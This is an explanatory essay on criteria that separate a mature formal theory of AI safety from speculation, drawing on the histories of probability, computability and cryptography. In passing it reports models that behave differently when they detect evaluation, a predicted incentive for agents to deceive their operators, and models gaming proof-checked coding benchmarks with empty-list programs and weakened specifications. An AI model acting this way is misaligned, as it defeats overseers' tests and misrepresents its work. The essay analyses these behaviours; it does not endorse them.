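# Criteria for telling a mature formal theory of AI safety from speculation

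## What is a formal theory of AI safety supposed to be?

A formal theory of AI safety would consist of explicit definitions and assumptions about AI systems, and results that people have proved from them and can use to prove more. It would state exactly what it means for an AI system to be safe and why a particular system is safe. Researchers have pursued the idea since the early 2000s, mostly for machines more capable than people. They still disagree about how much of such a theory exists.

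### Friendly AI, alignment and MIRI

In 2000, Eliezer Yudkowsky founded the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, now the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), with Brian and Sabine Atkins. By MIRI's own account, its first goal was to speed up the development of smarter-than-human AI. Within about three years, Yudkowsky had come to see the values of such an AI as a problem in their own right, and the institute shifted most of its research to that problem.

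Yudkowsky called the goal Friendly AI, which *What is Friendly AI?* (2001) defines as an AI whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humanity. His longer *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) spends some 280 pages on how to design the goal system of a benevolent machine. It is a work of design and philosophy and contains no body of theorems, which critics complained about for years. Its opening also doesn't settle what Friendly behaviour is. Yudkowsky summarises it as "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but adds that this summary should make sense to fellow humans and not to a young AI. A mathematical definition would have to spell out what counts as coercion, because it couldn't rely on the rough idea a human reader already has.

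In January 2013 the institute took its present name. The immediate reason was that it had sold its annual conference to Singularity University and agreed to end the confusion between the two brands (MIRI, 2013). According to Open Philanthropy, a foundation that later funded MIRI, the institute also changed its work that year, moving to highly theoretical technical research after several years spent mainly explaining the problem to the public and to intellectuals.

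Agent foundations is the mathematical study of idealised reasoners and decision-makers, done in the hope of understanding advanced AI. *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (Soares and Fallenstein, 2014) sets out a plan for this research. It calls a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if the system reliably pursues beneficial goals. The term "alignment" is now normally used more broadly, to mean making any AI system pursue what its designers or users intend.

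### Why testing did not seem enough

Software makers gain confidence in a program mostly by running it. Soares and Fallenstein thought this inadequate for a machine that could outthink its makers, and used an electronics experiment to show why. In 2002 Jon Bird and Paul Layzell used a genetic algorithm, a program that develops designs by variation and selection, to try to make an oscillator. It produced something closer to a radio, which used tracks on the circuit board to pick up and amplify oscillating signals from nearby computers. The algorithm would not have found this design on a simulated board with only the features that seemed relevant, so the simulation would have given no warning of it. A superintelligent planner would have many more ways to leave the tested conditions, and its mistakes could be catastrophic. Soares and Fallenstein therefore wanted an understanding of why the system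 should behave well outside those conditions, in addition to tests.

Yudkowsky had given another reason on a mailing list in 2005, in a passage that MIRI's *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don't Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness* (2013) reprints. It concerns an AI that rewrites its own code. Suppose, for illustration, that each rewrite independently has one chance in a thousand of spoiling the AI's goals. The goals then have about one chance in 22,000 of surviving ten thousand rewrites. Yudkowsky argued that if the axioms are consistent, a proof with ten thousand steps is as reliable as a proof with ten, because the steps add "no independent sources of failure". The argument is good, but a proof guarantees only the property it proves. If the programmers defined the goals wrongly at the start, rewrites proven to preserve those goals will also preserve the mistake.

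A more practical difficulty with testing is that some models can now tell an evaluation from real use and change their behaviour to match, according to the press release *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks*, carried by AAP. Public funders have also looked for alternatives. David Dalrymple (2023), writing for the British research funder ARIA in *Mathematics for Safe AI*, called mathematical proof a "critical but underexplored foundation" for verifying AI.

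In their considered statements, proponents of formal work on AI safety have not claimed that proofs would bring certainty. MIRI wrote in 2013 that nobody could build a "provably friendly" AI in the strongest sense, and that its staff tried to avoid the phrase. In *My research agenda in agent foundations*, Alex Altair (2023) uses proofs to understand how systems behave and says that provably safe AI is not the aim.

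### The parts of a formal theory

Soares and Fallenstein asked for an exact account of the problem the system should solve and an exact account of why this practical system should be expected to solve it. They thought work on the first could start immediately, while the second had to wait until there was a system to examine. Providing both accounts requires four kinds of material, which can all be shown with a simple program that sorts a list of numbers.

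A formal theory of a sorting program includes definitions, such as "a list is in order if no number in it is larger than the next". It also includes assumptions, for example that the computer can store a whole number of any size. People use the definitions and assumptions to prove theorems, such as "for every list of numbers, the program's output is in order". The theory also needs some reason to believe that the code on an actual chip behaves like the function in the theorem.

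CRA's *The Surprising Security Benefits of End-to-End Formal Proofs* (2018) contrasts proofs about a mathematical model of a program with proofs about the code that runs, which ideally extend down to the operating system and the hardware. This gap between model and reality might cause less trouble in AI than in physics. Timothy Nguyen's *The Role of Rigor in Artificial Intelligence* (2026) points out that a neural network already consists of mathematics and code, so theorists need not worry that a material object differs from their model of it. Theorists still face difficulties because the networks have millions to trillions of parameters, and real data are too complex and noisy to meet the clean conditions that make the mathematics manageable.

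Formal notation and research agendas can both resemble a formal theory. Anyone can write U for human welfare and declare that a safe AI maximises U, but until somebody defines U, the formula adds nothing to the same claim in English. The research agenda by Soares and Fallenstein sets out a series of "technical problems", such as what sort of reasoning would lead an agent to treat itself as possibly flawed and accept correction. A good list of questions may be very valuable, but nobody can derive anything from it.

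The same agenda also includes the argument that nearly all goals are easier to reach with more resources, so a superintelligent agent would by default have an incentive to take resources that people are using. This may well be true, but as stated it leaves open which goals count, what a resource is and how many goals "nearly all" covers. A sceptic and a believer can therefore both accept the wording and still disagree about every case.

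Engineers also rely on empirical regularities, such as the tendency of networks trained with more computing power to perform better. Nguyen observes that such predictions usually hold only in closely related settings, whereas the gravity that acts at the Earth's surface also keeps the Moon in orbit. Advocates of a formal theory are worried about what happens when engineers depart from what they have done before, because the regularities may not hold there.

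### Four tests and a sorting program

Four questions help to separate a result that advances a theory from one that merely looks technical:

1. Is the proof valid?
2. Does the definition capture what people meant?
3. Do the assumptions hold of real systems?
4. Do later results build on it?

In its 2013 essay, MIRI raises closely related questions about validity, definitions and assumptions when it warns about encryption schemes that their makers call "provably secure". The question about later results applies more to the field than to a single theorem.

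Suppose a programmer promises a sorting program with a proof of correctness. The specification, the formal statement of what the program must do, requires only that the output be in order. The programmer delivers a program that returns an empty list whatever the input. An empty list has no numbers out of order, so it meets the specification, and a proof assistant (software that checks every step of a proof written in a formal language) accepts the proof. The proof is valid even though the program discards the customer's data.

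Teachers of the subject have standard examples of such programs. Lecture notes from Northeastern University give one that meets the condition by keeping only the first item. A slide in the University of Washington's *Another classic mis-specification* has one that meets it by overwriting the list with 1, 2, 3 and so on.

The fix is to also require that each item occur as often in the output as in the input. Without the count, a program given the list 3, 3, 1 could return 1, 3, which contains every value in the input and no others but loses one of the threes. *Specifications in Practice*, a set of course notes for the proof assistant Lean, combines this condition with the requirement that the output be in order, and proves that insertion sort meets both. Insertion sort takes the items one at a time and puts each into its place in a list already in order. The proof shows that inserting a number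 keeps the list in order and adds that number without losing any other. Repeating the argument for each item covers lists of every length.

The definition is now right for plain numbers. For a list of people sorted by surname, though, the user may also want two Smiths to stay in their original order, and neither condition requires that. No proof can settle whether this matters, because it depends on what the list is for.

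This problem occurs in current AI research. *A benchmark for vericoding* (2025) studies language models that write a program along with a proof that it meets a specification. One task, taken from an earlier benchmark, was to sort a list and remove the duplicates. The specification required the output to be in order, and required a number to be in the output if and only if it was in the input and appeared exactly once in the output. A model wrote a program that returned an empty list, and the proof checker accepted it. An empty list contains no numbers, so both sides of the "if and only if" are false for every number and the condition holds.

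*VeriContest* (2026) reports a subtler case, in which Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 wrote a correct search for the first and last position of a number in a sorted list, but proved only that the answer had two entries. In *Verus-SpecGym* (2026), a model that should have required two numbers to have no common factor greater than 1 required only that they not both be even, which allows 3 and 6. If specifications of simple programs can go wrong like this, people have reason to worry about specifying "beneficial". MIRI expected friendliness to be much harder to specify than security, because it involves a lot of philosophy.

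Validity can fail too. In 2007 Alexandra Boldyreva and colleagues published a digital signature scheme with a security proof, and two years later another team showed an easy way to break it. The four-page proof contained an error that had gone unnoticed. Proof assistants make this kind of failure much rarer, and validity is the only one of the four questions that can largely be checked by machine.

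Binary search is the classic example of a program that was proved correct but failed because the proof's assumptions did not hold on a real machine. It finds an item in an ordered list by repeatedly halving the part still to be searched. Jon Bentley had proved a version correct in a well-known textbook and tested it, but Joshua Bloch (2006) reported in *Extra, Extra* that it contained a bug that had been there for about two decades. The program finds the middle of a stretch by adding the positions of its two ends and dividing by two. This always works in mathematics, but on a machine with 32-bit whole numbers nothing can exceed 2,147,483,647, and once a list has about a billion items the sum can pass this limit and come out negative. The proof's logic was valid, but it assumed that numbers could be of any size. Bloch added that the same bug affects mergesort, so a sorting program can have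 a sound definition and a valid proof and still fail on a long enough list.

Cryptographers know that their security proofs have limits. The proofs typically show that breaking a scheme would require solving another problem, such as factoring a large number, that cryptographers assume, but have not proved, is hard. The proofs also usually leave out the physical computer, whose power consumption can sometimes give an attacker enough information to break the system.

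Finally, a result can be tested by building on it. In *Formally Verifying an Efficient Sorter*, Beckert, Sanders and colleagues verified one of the fastest general-purpose sorting programs and presented the work as a step towards a collection of basic components that are both efficient and provably correct. Later proofs can then rely on the theorems about these components. For example, binary search needs an ordered list, so a proof about a customer database can cite the theorem about the sorting program. If that theorem used the faulty specification, the database's author would get stuck trying to prove that a search finds every customer in the original file, because the theorem does not guarantee that any customer is still there. Attempts to build on a result can therefore expose a bad definition that no check of the proof would catch. They won't always, because people who share the same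 wrong definition can build on it for a long time.

### Formal and mature

"Formal" describes how people state and derive a claim, while "mature" describes how much others can rely on it. A claim can have either property without the other.

Speculation can be reasonable. The 2014 agenda predicted, without a proof, that advanced agents would have incentives to deceive their operators, and by 2026 evaluators had to account for models that behave differently under test. That doesn't confirm the agenda's explanation, but anyone who had ignored the warning because it lacked a proof would have been less prepared. Soares and Fallenstein admitted that their research might turn out to be irrelevant, but judged that making no preparations was the larger risk.

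A theorem can be true but irrelevant, like the one about the empty list. *Why theorems?* defends theorem-proving in AI safety, and one reader objected that researchers can calculate guarantees from their assumptions "and then reality will still do something unexpected". Altair (2025), in *Agent foundations: not really math, not really science*, answers this sort of doubt with the example of Alan Turing, who worked out what computation is without running experiments. One commenter replied that people remember Turing because the mathematics turned out to apply, and forget the far larger amount of mathematics that never did. Another answered that most experiments are forgotten too. Neither track record can show whether a given theorem about idealised agents holds for a machine that somebody will build, so the four questions have to be asked about each result separately.

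In the 2023 agenda, Altair defines agent foundations partly by the lack of formal foundations so far, and calls the field pre-paradigmatic. The term comes from the historian Thomas Kuhn and describes a science whose members have yet to agree on its problems and methods.

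## How did formal theories in other fields grow out of earlier results?

People who want a mathematical theory of AI safety often point to fields that already have mathematical theories of their own. Probability, computation and cryptography all began with results much narrower than the theories that followed. A precursor result may be a special case solved before the general problem, a definition of something people had understood only loosely, a reduction (a proof that solving one problem would also solve another), or a limit (a proof that no method can do a certain thing).

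### Probability

In 1654 Blaise Pascal and Pierre de Fermat exchanged letters about how to divide the stakes of a game that stops early. Suppose Ann and Ben each put in 32 coins, the first to win three rounds takes all 64, and they stop when Ann leads by two rounds to one. Fermat listed the ways the game could have continued. Two more rounds would have settled it, which gives four equally likely continuations. Ann wins in three of them, so she should get 48 coins. Pascal worked backwards. If Ann won the next round, she would have 64 coins, and if she lost it, the score would be level and her share would be 32. She is therefore sure of 32 coins and has an even chance of winning the other 32, so her share is again 48.

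The letters dealt with a special case, games with a limited number of equally likely outcomes. Christiaan Huygens wrote a short textbook in 1657 based on the idea of a fair value for an uncertain prize. In a book published in 1713, Jacob Bernoulli proved that over many repeated trials, the observed frequency of an outcome will very probably be close to its true probability. This connected the arithmetic of games to data such as records of deaths. Insurers and astronomers came to rely on probability long before anybody had a satisfactory definition of it. The usual definition, which Pierre-Simon Laplace made standard, was the number of favourable cases divided by the number of equally possible cases.

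Joseph Bertrand showed in 1889 that treating all cases as equally likely can give conflicting answers when there are infinitely many cases. He asked how likely a random chord of a circle (a straight line joining two points on the circle) is to be longer than the side of an equilateral triangle that just fits inside the circle. The probability is 1/3 if you choose the two end points at random. It is 1/2 if you choose a point at random along a radius and draw the chord through it at right angles to the radius, and 1/4 if you choose the chord's midpoint at random inside the circle. All three calculations are correct, but they give different answers because "at random" doesn't specify how to choose the chord.

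Andrei Kolmogorov's 1933 axioms deal with this by requiring the mathematician to say what the words mean. He started with a set of outcomes and a rule that gives each event a number, its probability. No probability may be negative, and the whole set must have probability 1. If no two events in a list can happen together, the probability that one of them happens must equal the sum of their probabilities, even if the list is infinite. Bertrand's three ways of drawing a line are then three different rules. Kolmogorov could do this because Émile Borel and Henri Lebesgue had worked out a general theory of length and area around 1900, which let him treat probability as a kind of area with a total of 1. The modern mathematics of processes that vary randomly over time, such as share prices, rests on his axioms.

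Kolmogorov published his axioms for probability in 1933, 279 years after the letters between Pascal and Fermat, and mathematicians did a great deal of useful work in between. He deliberately left open what a probability is. Statisticians still disagree about whether it is a long-run frequency or a degree of belief, but both camps use the same axioms.

### Computation

In 1928 David Hilbert and Wilhelm Ackermann asked for a procedure that would decide, for any statement in a basic language of logic, whether it is true on logical grounds alone. Finding one would not have required a general definition of "procedure", but proving that none exists did, because the proof had to rule out every possible procedure.

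In 1936, Alonzo Church published a definition of what a step-by-step procedure can calculate, using a notation for functions that he had developed for other purposes. He proved that no such procedure can determine, for every statement of first-order logic, whether it is provable. Kurt Gödel had found the definition unsatisfactory when Church first proposed it. Gödel wanted an argument that started from generally accepted properties of calculation.

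Alan Turing independently supplied such an argument later that year. He considered a human clerk doing sums on paper, which is what the word "computer" then meant. The clerk can tell apart only a limited number of symbols, can look at only a few of them at a time, and has only a limited number of states of mind. Turing defined an abstract machine with the same limits and argued that it could do whatever the clerk could do by following rules. He then proved that his definition covers exactly the same functions as Church's, and Gödel was persuaded. Nobody can prove that the definition is right, because the idea it is meant to capture, what a clerk can do by following rules, is informal. The best evidence for it is that people who started from quite different ideas arrived at the same functions.

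The limit is easiest to see in a later version of Turing's argument. Suppose a program H could tell whether any program eventually stops on a given input. Then we could write a program D that takes a program's text, uses H to find out whether that program stops when given its own text, and does the opposite. Given its own text, D would stop if and only if it didn't stop, so H cannot exist. Turing answered Hilbert and Ackermann by reduction, showing that their procedure, if it existed, would also answer a question about his machines that no machine can answer.

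Turing's paper also described a universal machine, which can read a description of any other machine and imitate it. General-purpose electronic computers appeared about a decade later. Historians argue about how much their designers took from Turing, but the theory did not have to change when the computers were built. In the 1960s and 1970s, researchers began counting the steps Turing's machines take, so they could ask which problems a computer can solve in a reasonable time. The claims of modern cryptography could not be stated without this way of measuring computation.

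Turing defined computation before computers were built, which is why advocates of early theoretical work like this example. But he could already study clerks who calculated by hand, and check his definition against what they did.

### Cryptography: a definition of secrecy

Claude Shannon published a definition of an unbreakable cipher in 1949. A cipher has perfect secrecy if seeing the encrypted text doesn't change the probability of any possible message. Suppose Ann wants to send Ben a 1 for yes or a 0 for no, and they have secretly tossed a coin beforehand. If it came up heads, she swaps 0 and 1 before sending. An eavesdropper is equally likely to see a 0 or a 1 whichever answer Ann meant, so even unlimited computing power is no help. Shannon also proved that a perfectly secret cipher needs at least as many possible keys as possible messages. Ann and Ben therefore need a new coin toss for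 every bit they send, which strangers on the internet have no way to arrange in advance.

After Shannon, anybody who wanted short keys had to accept less than perfect secrecy. In 1976, Whitfield Diffie and Martin Hellman proposed methods that an attacker could defeat in principle but not, they hoped, in any feasible time. These methods let two strangers agree on a secret in public. Suppose they openly choose the numbers 23 and 5. Ann secretly picks 4, works out 5⁴, and sends the remainder after dividing by 23, which is also 4. Ben secretly picks 3 and sends the remainder of 5³, which is 10. Ann then raises the 10 she received to the power 4, Ben raises the 4 he received to the power 3, and both divide by 23 to get the same remainder, 18, which is their shared secret. An eavesdropper has seen only 23, 5, 4 and 10. Recovering the secret from these is easy with numbers this small, but nobody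 at the time knew a fast way to do it with numbers hundreds of digits long.

Ronald Rivest, Adi Shamir and Leonard Adleman soon followed with RSA, in which anybody can encrypt a message with a public key but only the holder of a private key can decrypt it. Basic RSA turns the same message into the same encrypted text every time, so an eavesdropper who suspects that the message is either "buy" or "sell" can encrypt both words with the public key and see which one matches. This reveals the message without revealing the private key, so it was wrong to define security as "nobody can find the key".

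Shafi Goldwasser and Silvio Micali published a better one in 1982. Cryptographers now usually state it as a game:

1. A challenger creates a public key and a private key, and gives the attacker the public key.
2. The attacker chooses two messages of equal length.
3. The challenger tosses a coin to pick one of the messages, encrypts it and hands over the result.
4. The attacker guesses which message it was.

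An attacker who guesses blindly wins half the time. The scheme is secure if, for every attacker who works in feasible time,

probability of winning ≤ 1/2 + ε(n),

where n is the length of the key and ε(n) is negligible. "Feasible" means that the number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of n. "Negligible" means that ε(n) eventually becomes smaller than 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on, for every fixed power. So 1/2ⁿ is negligible and 1/n¹⁰ is not, because an attacker with an edge of 1/n¹⁰ could feasibly repeat the attack and add up the evidence. The definition has to allow some edge, since an attacker might hit on the private key by luck.

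The attacker picks the messages, so the game includes the case of "buy" and "sell", which means secure encryption must involve randomness. Goldwasser and Micali also proved that if no feasible attacker can win the game, none can learn anything about a message from its encrypted form. This was a good reason to trust the definition, because preventing an attacker from winning a guessing game seems much narrower than preventing them from learning anything.

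### How a proof by reduction works

Goldwasser and Micali's scheme encrypts one bit at a time. In a simplified version, the recipient picks two large prime numbers that each leave a remainder of 3 when divided by 4, keeps them secret and publishes their product, N. To encrypt a 0, the sender squares a random number, divides the square by N and sends the remainder. To encrypt a 1, the sender computes a remainder the same way but subtracts it from N and sends the result, which mathematicians treat as the negative of a square.

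If the primes are 7 and 11, N is 77. With 5 as the random number, an encrypted 0 is 5² = 25, and an encrypted 1 is 77 − 25 = 52. To decrypt a number, the owner divides it by 7 and checks the remainder, which is 0, 1, 2 or 4 for a square. Dividing 25 leaves 4, so it stands for 0, and dividing 52 leaves 3, so it stands for 1. Goldwasser and Micali assumed that without the primes nobody can feasibly tell which encrypted numbers are squares.

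Suppose an attacker, Eve, can win the game with probability 1/2 + ε, where ε is not negligible. Someone who has N and wants to know whether a given number is a square can use her guesses. They give Eve N as the public key and the number as the encrypted message, then answer "square" if she guesses 0 and "not a square" if she guesses 1. Everything Eve sees looks exactly as it would in a real game, so their answer is right with probability 1/2 + ε. Therefore, if nobody can feasibly recognise the squares, no such attacker can exist.

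For longer messages, the proof changes one message into the other one bit at a time. If Eve has an edge of ε in telling apart two 1,000-bit messages, the average single-bit change gives her an edge of at least ε/1,000. The conclusion still holds, but the guarantee is a thousand times weaker, so a careful engineer would choose a longer key. Other proofs by reduction are usually harder but have the same form. The cryptographer assumes a successful attacker, builds a solver for the hard problem around it, shows that the attacker could not tell this setup from a real attack, and calculates how much running time the construction adds and how much success probability it loses.

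The definition did not cover tampering with encrypted messages. In this scheme, anyone can flip an encrypted bit by subtracting it from N, without knowing whether it was a 0 or a 1. That would make the scheme unsafe for sealed bids in an auction, but it still meets the definition, because the attacker in the game only listens. Around 1990 cryptographers wrote stricter games in which the attacker can also submit other encrypted texts and see them decrypted. In 1998 Daniel Bleichenbacher showed that attackers could exploit this kind of access in software that protected web connections.

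In 1985, Goldwasser, Micali and Charles Rackoff again used the idea of telling two things apart, this time to define zero-knowledge proofs, which convince someone that a statement is true and reveal nothing else. A proof meets the definition if someone without the secret could have produced a record of the conversation between prover and verifier that nobody can feasibly tell from a real one. A year later, Oded Goldreich, Micali and Avi Wigderson proved that if secure encryption exists, every statement with a short, checkable proof also has a zero-knowledge proof.

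Their method works on maps. Ann knows how to colour a map with three colours so that no two neighbouring countries match. She shuffles the three colours and encrypts the colour of each country. Ben then chooses one border, and Ann reveals the colours on either side of it. They repeat this with a fresh shuffle each round. If Ann is lying, at least one border is wrong, and after enough rounds Ben will almost certainly find it. If she is honest, he only ever sees two different colours in random order. Computer scientists had shown in the 1970s how to translate every statement of the relevant kind into a question about colouring maps, so the method covers all of them. The theorem depends on the definition of secure encryption and on the theory of computation, and would have been hard even to state in 1976.

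### What happens when an assumption is in doubt

On 5 December 2026, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI said in a joint statement that their researchers, while testing unreleased models, had separately found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They wrote that the weaknesses are "in the underlying mathematics and have always existed". They said the findings pose no immediate threat to the public and don't affect the post-quantum standards, the newer schemes that the US standards agency NIST has chosen to withstand quantum computers. The companies did not name the affected schemes and are withholding their methods.

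Three days earlier, US security agencies had acknowledged discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use". The National Security Agency also told operators of sensitive government systems to remove several encryption methods, but Matishak and Martin (2026) point out in *Feds* that the agency's guidance doesn't state that anybody has broken or weakened them. According to Johnson (2026), in *OpenAI, Anthropic say their nonpublic cryptography research presents no ‘immediate threat’*, neither the companies nor the government has said whether the discoveries weaken some mathematical assumptions or defeat them completely. Outside engineers have made confident guesses, some of which appear in Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, but without official disclosure the public cannot tell which security proofs, if any, rely on an assumption that no longer holds.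 If a problem that a proof assumes to be hard turns out to be easy, the proof is still valid but no longer shows that the system is secure.

A July attack on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, is easier to study because the details are public. Nobody had deployed HAWK, but it had survived two rounds of expert review over two years as a candidate for a NIST standard. Its security depends on a hard problem about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Earlier researchers had proved that anybody who could efficiently find a certain kind of symmetry in the lattice could use it for an attack, but they did not know whether HAWK's lattice had one that could be found efficiently. Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that its model found one in about 60 hours of work. This reduced the number of steps needed to recover a key for the smallest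 version from about 2⁶⁴ to 2³⁸, or about 67 million times fewer. Larger keys remain impractical to attack, though users would need keys twice as long for the security they thought they had.

The exponential time hypothesis, which Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi introduced in 1999, states that for some constant c above zero, every method of deciding whether a set of simple constraints on n yes-or-no variables can all hold at once takes at least 2ᶜⁿ steps. Researchers used it to prove that, if it is true, many other problems are hard, such as finding large groups of mutual acquaintances in a network. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post on Computational Complexity, a blog by two theorists, describes OpenAI's October proof that the hypothesis is false. *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reports that there was a simpler proof by late November. The conditional results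 are still theorems, but they no longer give anybody a reason to think those problems are hard.

The new algorithm changed nothing in practice. Szeider, in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH*, calculated that it only does an exhaustive search unless the input has at least 2¹³¹⁰⁷¹ variables and clauses, far more than any computer could store. Anthropic's work on the lattices behind the post-quantum standards, published in November, has a similar gap between theory and practice. It includes a quantum attack that needs far fewer operations as lattices get larger than people had expected. But CIRG's *Initial Assessment of Anthropic’s Findings on Lattice Cryptography* (2026), by a group of outside cryptographers, estimates that using it against the smallest current standards would take far more than 2¹⁰⁰⁰ quantum operations, which is many more than older attacks need. Definitions like "negligible"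 describe what happens as keys grow without limit, but engineers have to choose a particular key length.

Goldwasser, who now also has a stake in a company that sells encryption products, sees the new attacks as part of how the field works. *In the age of AI and quantum computing, we need more cryptography* (Goldwasser, 2026) argues that confidence should come from surviving scrutiny and adapting to what it finds. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), hopes that AI attacks will leave people with real confidence in the hard problems that survive, unless the attacks undermine all of them at once. Both views depend on cryptographers being able to look up which schemes relied on an assumption when it fails, which a collection of clever ciphers would not allow. Shannon's proof, for example, relies on no hard problem, so no algorithm can undermine it.

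### When practice came first, and when theory failed

Thomas Newcomen had a working steam engine in 1712, and James Watt patented his major improvement in 1769, but Sadi Carnot published the first general theory of such engines only in 1824. He asked how much work could be obtained from heat, and answered with an argument that resembles a cryptographer's reduction. An engine more efficient than an ideal reversible one running between the same two temperatures could drive the reversible engine backwards, return all the heat to where it started and still have work left over. That would be perpetual motion, which is impossible, so no engine can be more efficient than the reversible one. In its modern form, Carnot's limit is about 21 per cent for an engine with a boiler at 100°C and a condenser at 20°C, meaning that the engine can never turn more than that share of the heat into work.

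Carnot's argument for a limit on the efficiency of heat engines wrongly assumed that heat was an indestructible fluid. Rudolf Clausius and William Thomson repaired the argument around 1850, and the limit still held. In the 1890s Rudolf Diesel designed an engine by trying to get closer to it. The theory was a great success, but it came more than a century after the first steam engines and did little to make them safe. Boilers kept exploding, including one on the steamboat *Sultana* that killed more than a thousand people in 1865. Inspection, insurance and engineering codes eventually did most to reduce such accidents. A sceptic can reasonably expect AI to go the same way. Someone on Soares and Fallenstein's side would reply that a society can learn from exploding boilers because each one destroys only a ship or a factory.

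Other formal theories were abandoned. Clark Hull, one of the leading American psychologists of the 1940s, tried to do for behaviour what Newton had done for motion. His *Principles of Behavior* (1943) sets out numbered postulates and derives consequences about how animals learn. It gives the strength of a habit its own unit, the hab, and multiplies habit strength by drive, such as hunger, to get the tendency to act. In this theory, a larger reward raises the maximum strength that a habit slowly approaches. But Leo Crespi had found in 1942 that rats sped up or slowed down almost at once when he changed the size of their reward. Hull later took the size of the reward out of habit strength and gave it a separate term. In 1954 Sigmund Koch published a long critique arguing that the theory's quantities had no firm connection to anything experimenters observed, and by the 1960s most psychologists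 had moved on from the theory. Hull's theory had explicit definitions, derivations and plenty of data, so even together these are not enough to keep a formal theory in use.

### Do advocates pick only the successes?

In *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* (2013), Luke Muehlhauser, then MIRI's executive director, describes the path he hoped Friendly AI would take. His main example is causation. Philosophers argued for centuries about how people can learn what causes what. In the 1990s Judea Pearl and others showed that data can sometimes reveal causes without an experiment, and engineers then wrote software to find them.

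Suppose, for example, that rain and the use of a sprinkler are unrelated overall, but that on days when the grass is wet, the sprinkler is less likely to have been on if it rained. If wet grass caused both, they would normally be related overall too, so wet grass is not their common cause unless several effects happen to cancel out exactly.

The history was less tidy than Muehlhauser's three stages. A commenter on *From Philosophy to Math to Engineering* pointed out that the biologist Sewall Wright had solved the case in which effects are proportional to their causes and the noise follows a bell curve decades before Pearl. Wright did this to answer practical questions about heredity.

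Muehlhauser wrote that researchers had turned toy versions of two pieces of the Friendly AI problem into mathematics in order to study them, but he did not claim that this solved the pieces. He warned that people are good at turning mathematics into engineering but much worse at turning philosophy into mathematics "without leaving anything out". For example, some very sophisticated thinkers had taken Solomonoff induction, an idealised method of prediction, for a complete solution to the problem of learning from experience. Muehlhauser held that it was not, for "relatively subtle reasons", and that a mistake like this could be fatal in a machine that improves itself.

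The warning fits the histories well. The 1982 definition of secure encryption left out attackers who tamper with messages, but cryptographers had years to notice the gap and write a better definition. Kolmogorov left out the meaning of probability without harming his theory. It can be hard to know whether an omission from a definition will cause problems before anyone builds on it.

The commenter who objected to Altair's use of Turing as an example had a point. Nobody has a list of all the formal programmes ever started, so nobody can say what share of them succeeded. The successes show that a vague idea can become an exact one, and roughly how, but they are no basis for estimating AI safety's chances. They are also a poor guide to how long the work will take, which matters to Muehlhauser because he accepts Nick Bostrom's description of it as "philosophy with a deadline". Cryptographers went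 from Shannon's definition to zero-knowledge proofs in 36 years, while probability took almost eight times as long to get its axioms.

### Telling a young field from a failing one

Thomas Kuhn's *The Structure of Scientific Revolutions* (1962) defines a paradigm as an achievement impressive enough to attract all of a field's researchers and open-ended enough to leave them problems to solve. Before researchers share one, rival schools each start again from their own foundations, as they did in the study of electricity before Benjamin Franklin. Once they share a paradigm, they stop defending first principles in books and write short papers for one another.

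People in agent foundations may be right to call their field pre-paradigmatic, but that doesn't mean a paradigm is coming. Kuhn thought it was an open question which parts of social science had ever acquired one. His stages also fit mathematics rather loosely, since for two centuries people agreed on how to solve most problems in probability without a sound definition of it.

In 1970, Imre Lakatos proposed a way to judge a field over time. In his account, a research programme has a core of ideas that its members refuse to give up and a belt of other assumptions that they adjust when something goes wrong. The programme is progressive if the adjustments lead to new predictions and some of these come true, as when Edmond Halley used Newton's theory to predict that a comet would return in 1758. It is degenerating if its members only patch the theory to fit what others have already found, which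 is roughly what Hull did after Crespi's experiments.

A mathematical programme may make no empirical predictions, but it can still solve problems that nobody had in mind when writing its definitions. Turing defined computability to answer a question about logic. In 1970 Yuri Matiyasevich used the same theory to complete a proof that no procedure can decide, for every polynomial equation, whether it has a solution in whole numbers. A programme would be degenerating if its members kept changing their definitions to escape counterexamples and never proved anything that outsiders wanted to use.

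Paul Feyerabend objected that this gives no advice about when to abandon a programme, since Lakatos allowed that a degenerating one might recover. Lakatos more or less accepted the point. He thought people could rationally stay with a degenerating programme as long as they admitted its poor record, and that funders and journals could rationally turn them down.

Some kinds of early result become useful sooner than others. A limit can be useful as soon as it is proved, because it saves others from attempting the impossible. Cryptographers could use Shannon's theorem about keys before they had any theory of public keys. A reduction is useful as soon as people care about the problem it links to. Special cases and definitions are harder to judge early. In 1654 nobody could have known that dividing the stakes of a game would lead to further results, and Gödel, who was as well placed as anyone to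 judge, doubted Church's definition of computability until he saw Turing's.

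## Does solving a problem with unlimited computing power count as progress?

Formal work on AI safety often starts by assuming unlimited computing power. A precise procedure that would work on an arbitrarily large computer is called an unbounded solution. Nate Soares, the new executive director of MIRI, defended this starting point in his 2015 essay *MIRI's Approach*. He argued that if you can't yet say how you would write a program for such a computer, you probably lack some of the concepts you need to design a practical version.

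MIRI's researchers looked for problems by asking what they would still be unable to solve if the challenge were far simpler, for example with a simple goal and an enormous computer. They then applied three filters. A problem had to be tractable, meaning that people could do useful mathematics on it straight away; uncrowded, meaning that researchers who only wanted more capable AI were unlikely to solve it along the way; and critical, meaning that people couldn't safely hand it over to an AI without solving it first. Soares thought few people would object to the filters, but he expected to have to defend the claim that problems found this way would matter whatever design future AI turned out to have.

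### Chess

In the 1830s Johann Maelzel exhibited the Mechanical Turk, a figure that appeared to play chess by clockwork. In an 1836 essay, reprinted in *The Works of Edgar Allan Poe, Volume 4*, Edgar Allan Poe correctly concluded that a man was hiding inside. But he argued this partly on the grounds that chess is the wrong kind of task for a machine. Charles Babbage's calculating engine could work, he said, because each step of a calculation follows from the one before, whereas "no one move in chess necessarily follows upon any one other".

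*Programming a Computer for Playing Chess* (Shannon, 1950) describes a fixed rule that a machine can follow without knowing the opponent's moves in advance, because the rule covers everything the opponent might do. The machine lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own replies to those, and so on until every line of play ends in a win, a draw or a loss. It then works backwards to find the best move.

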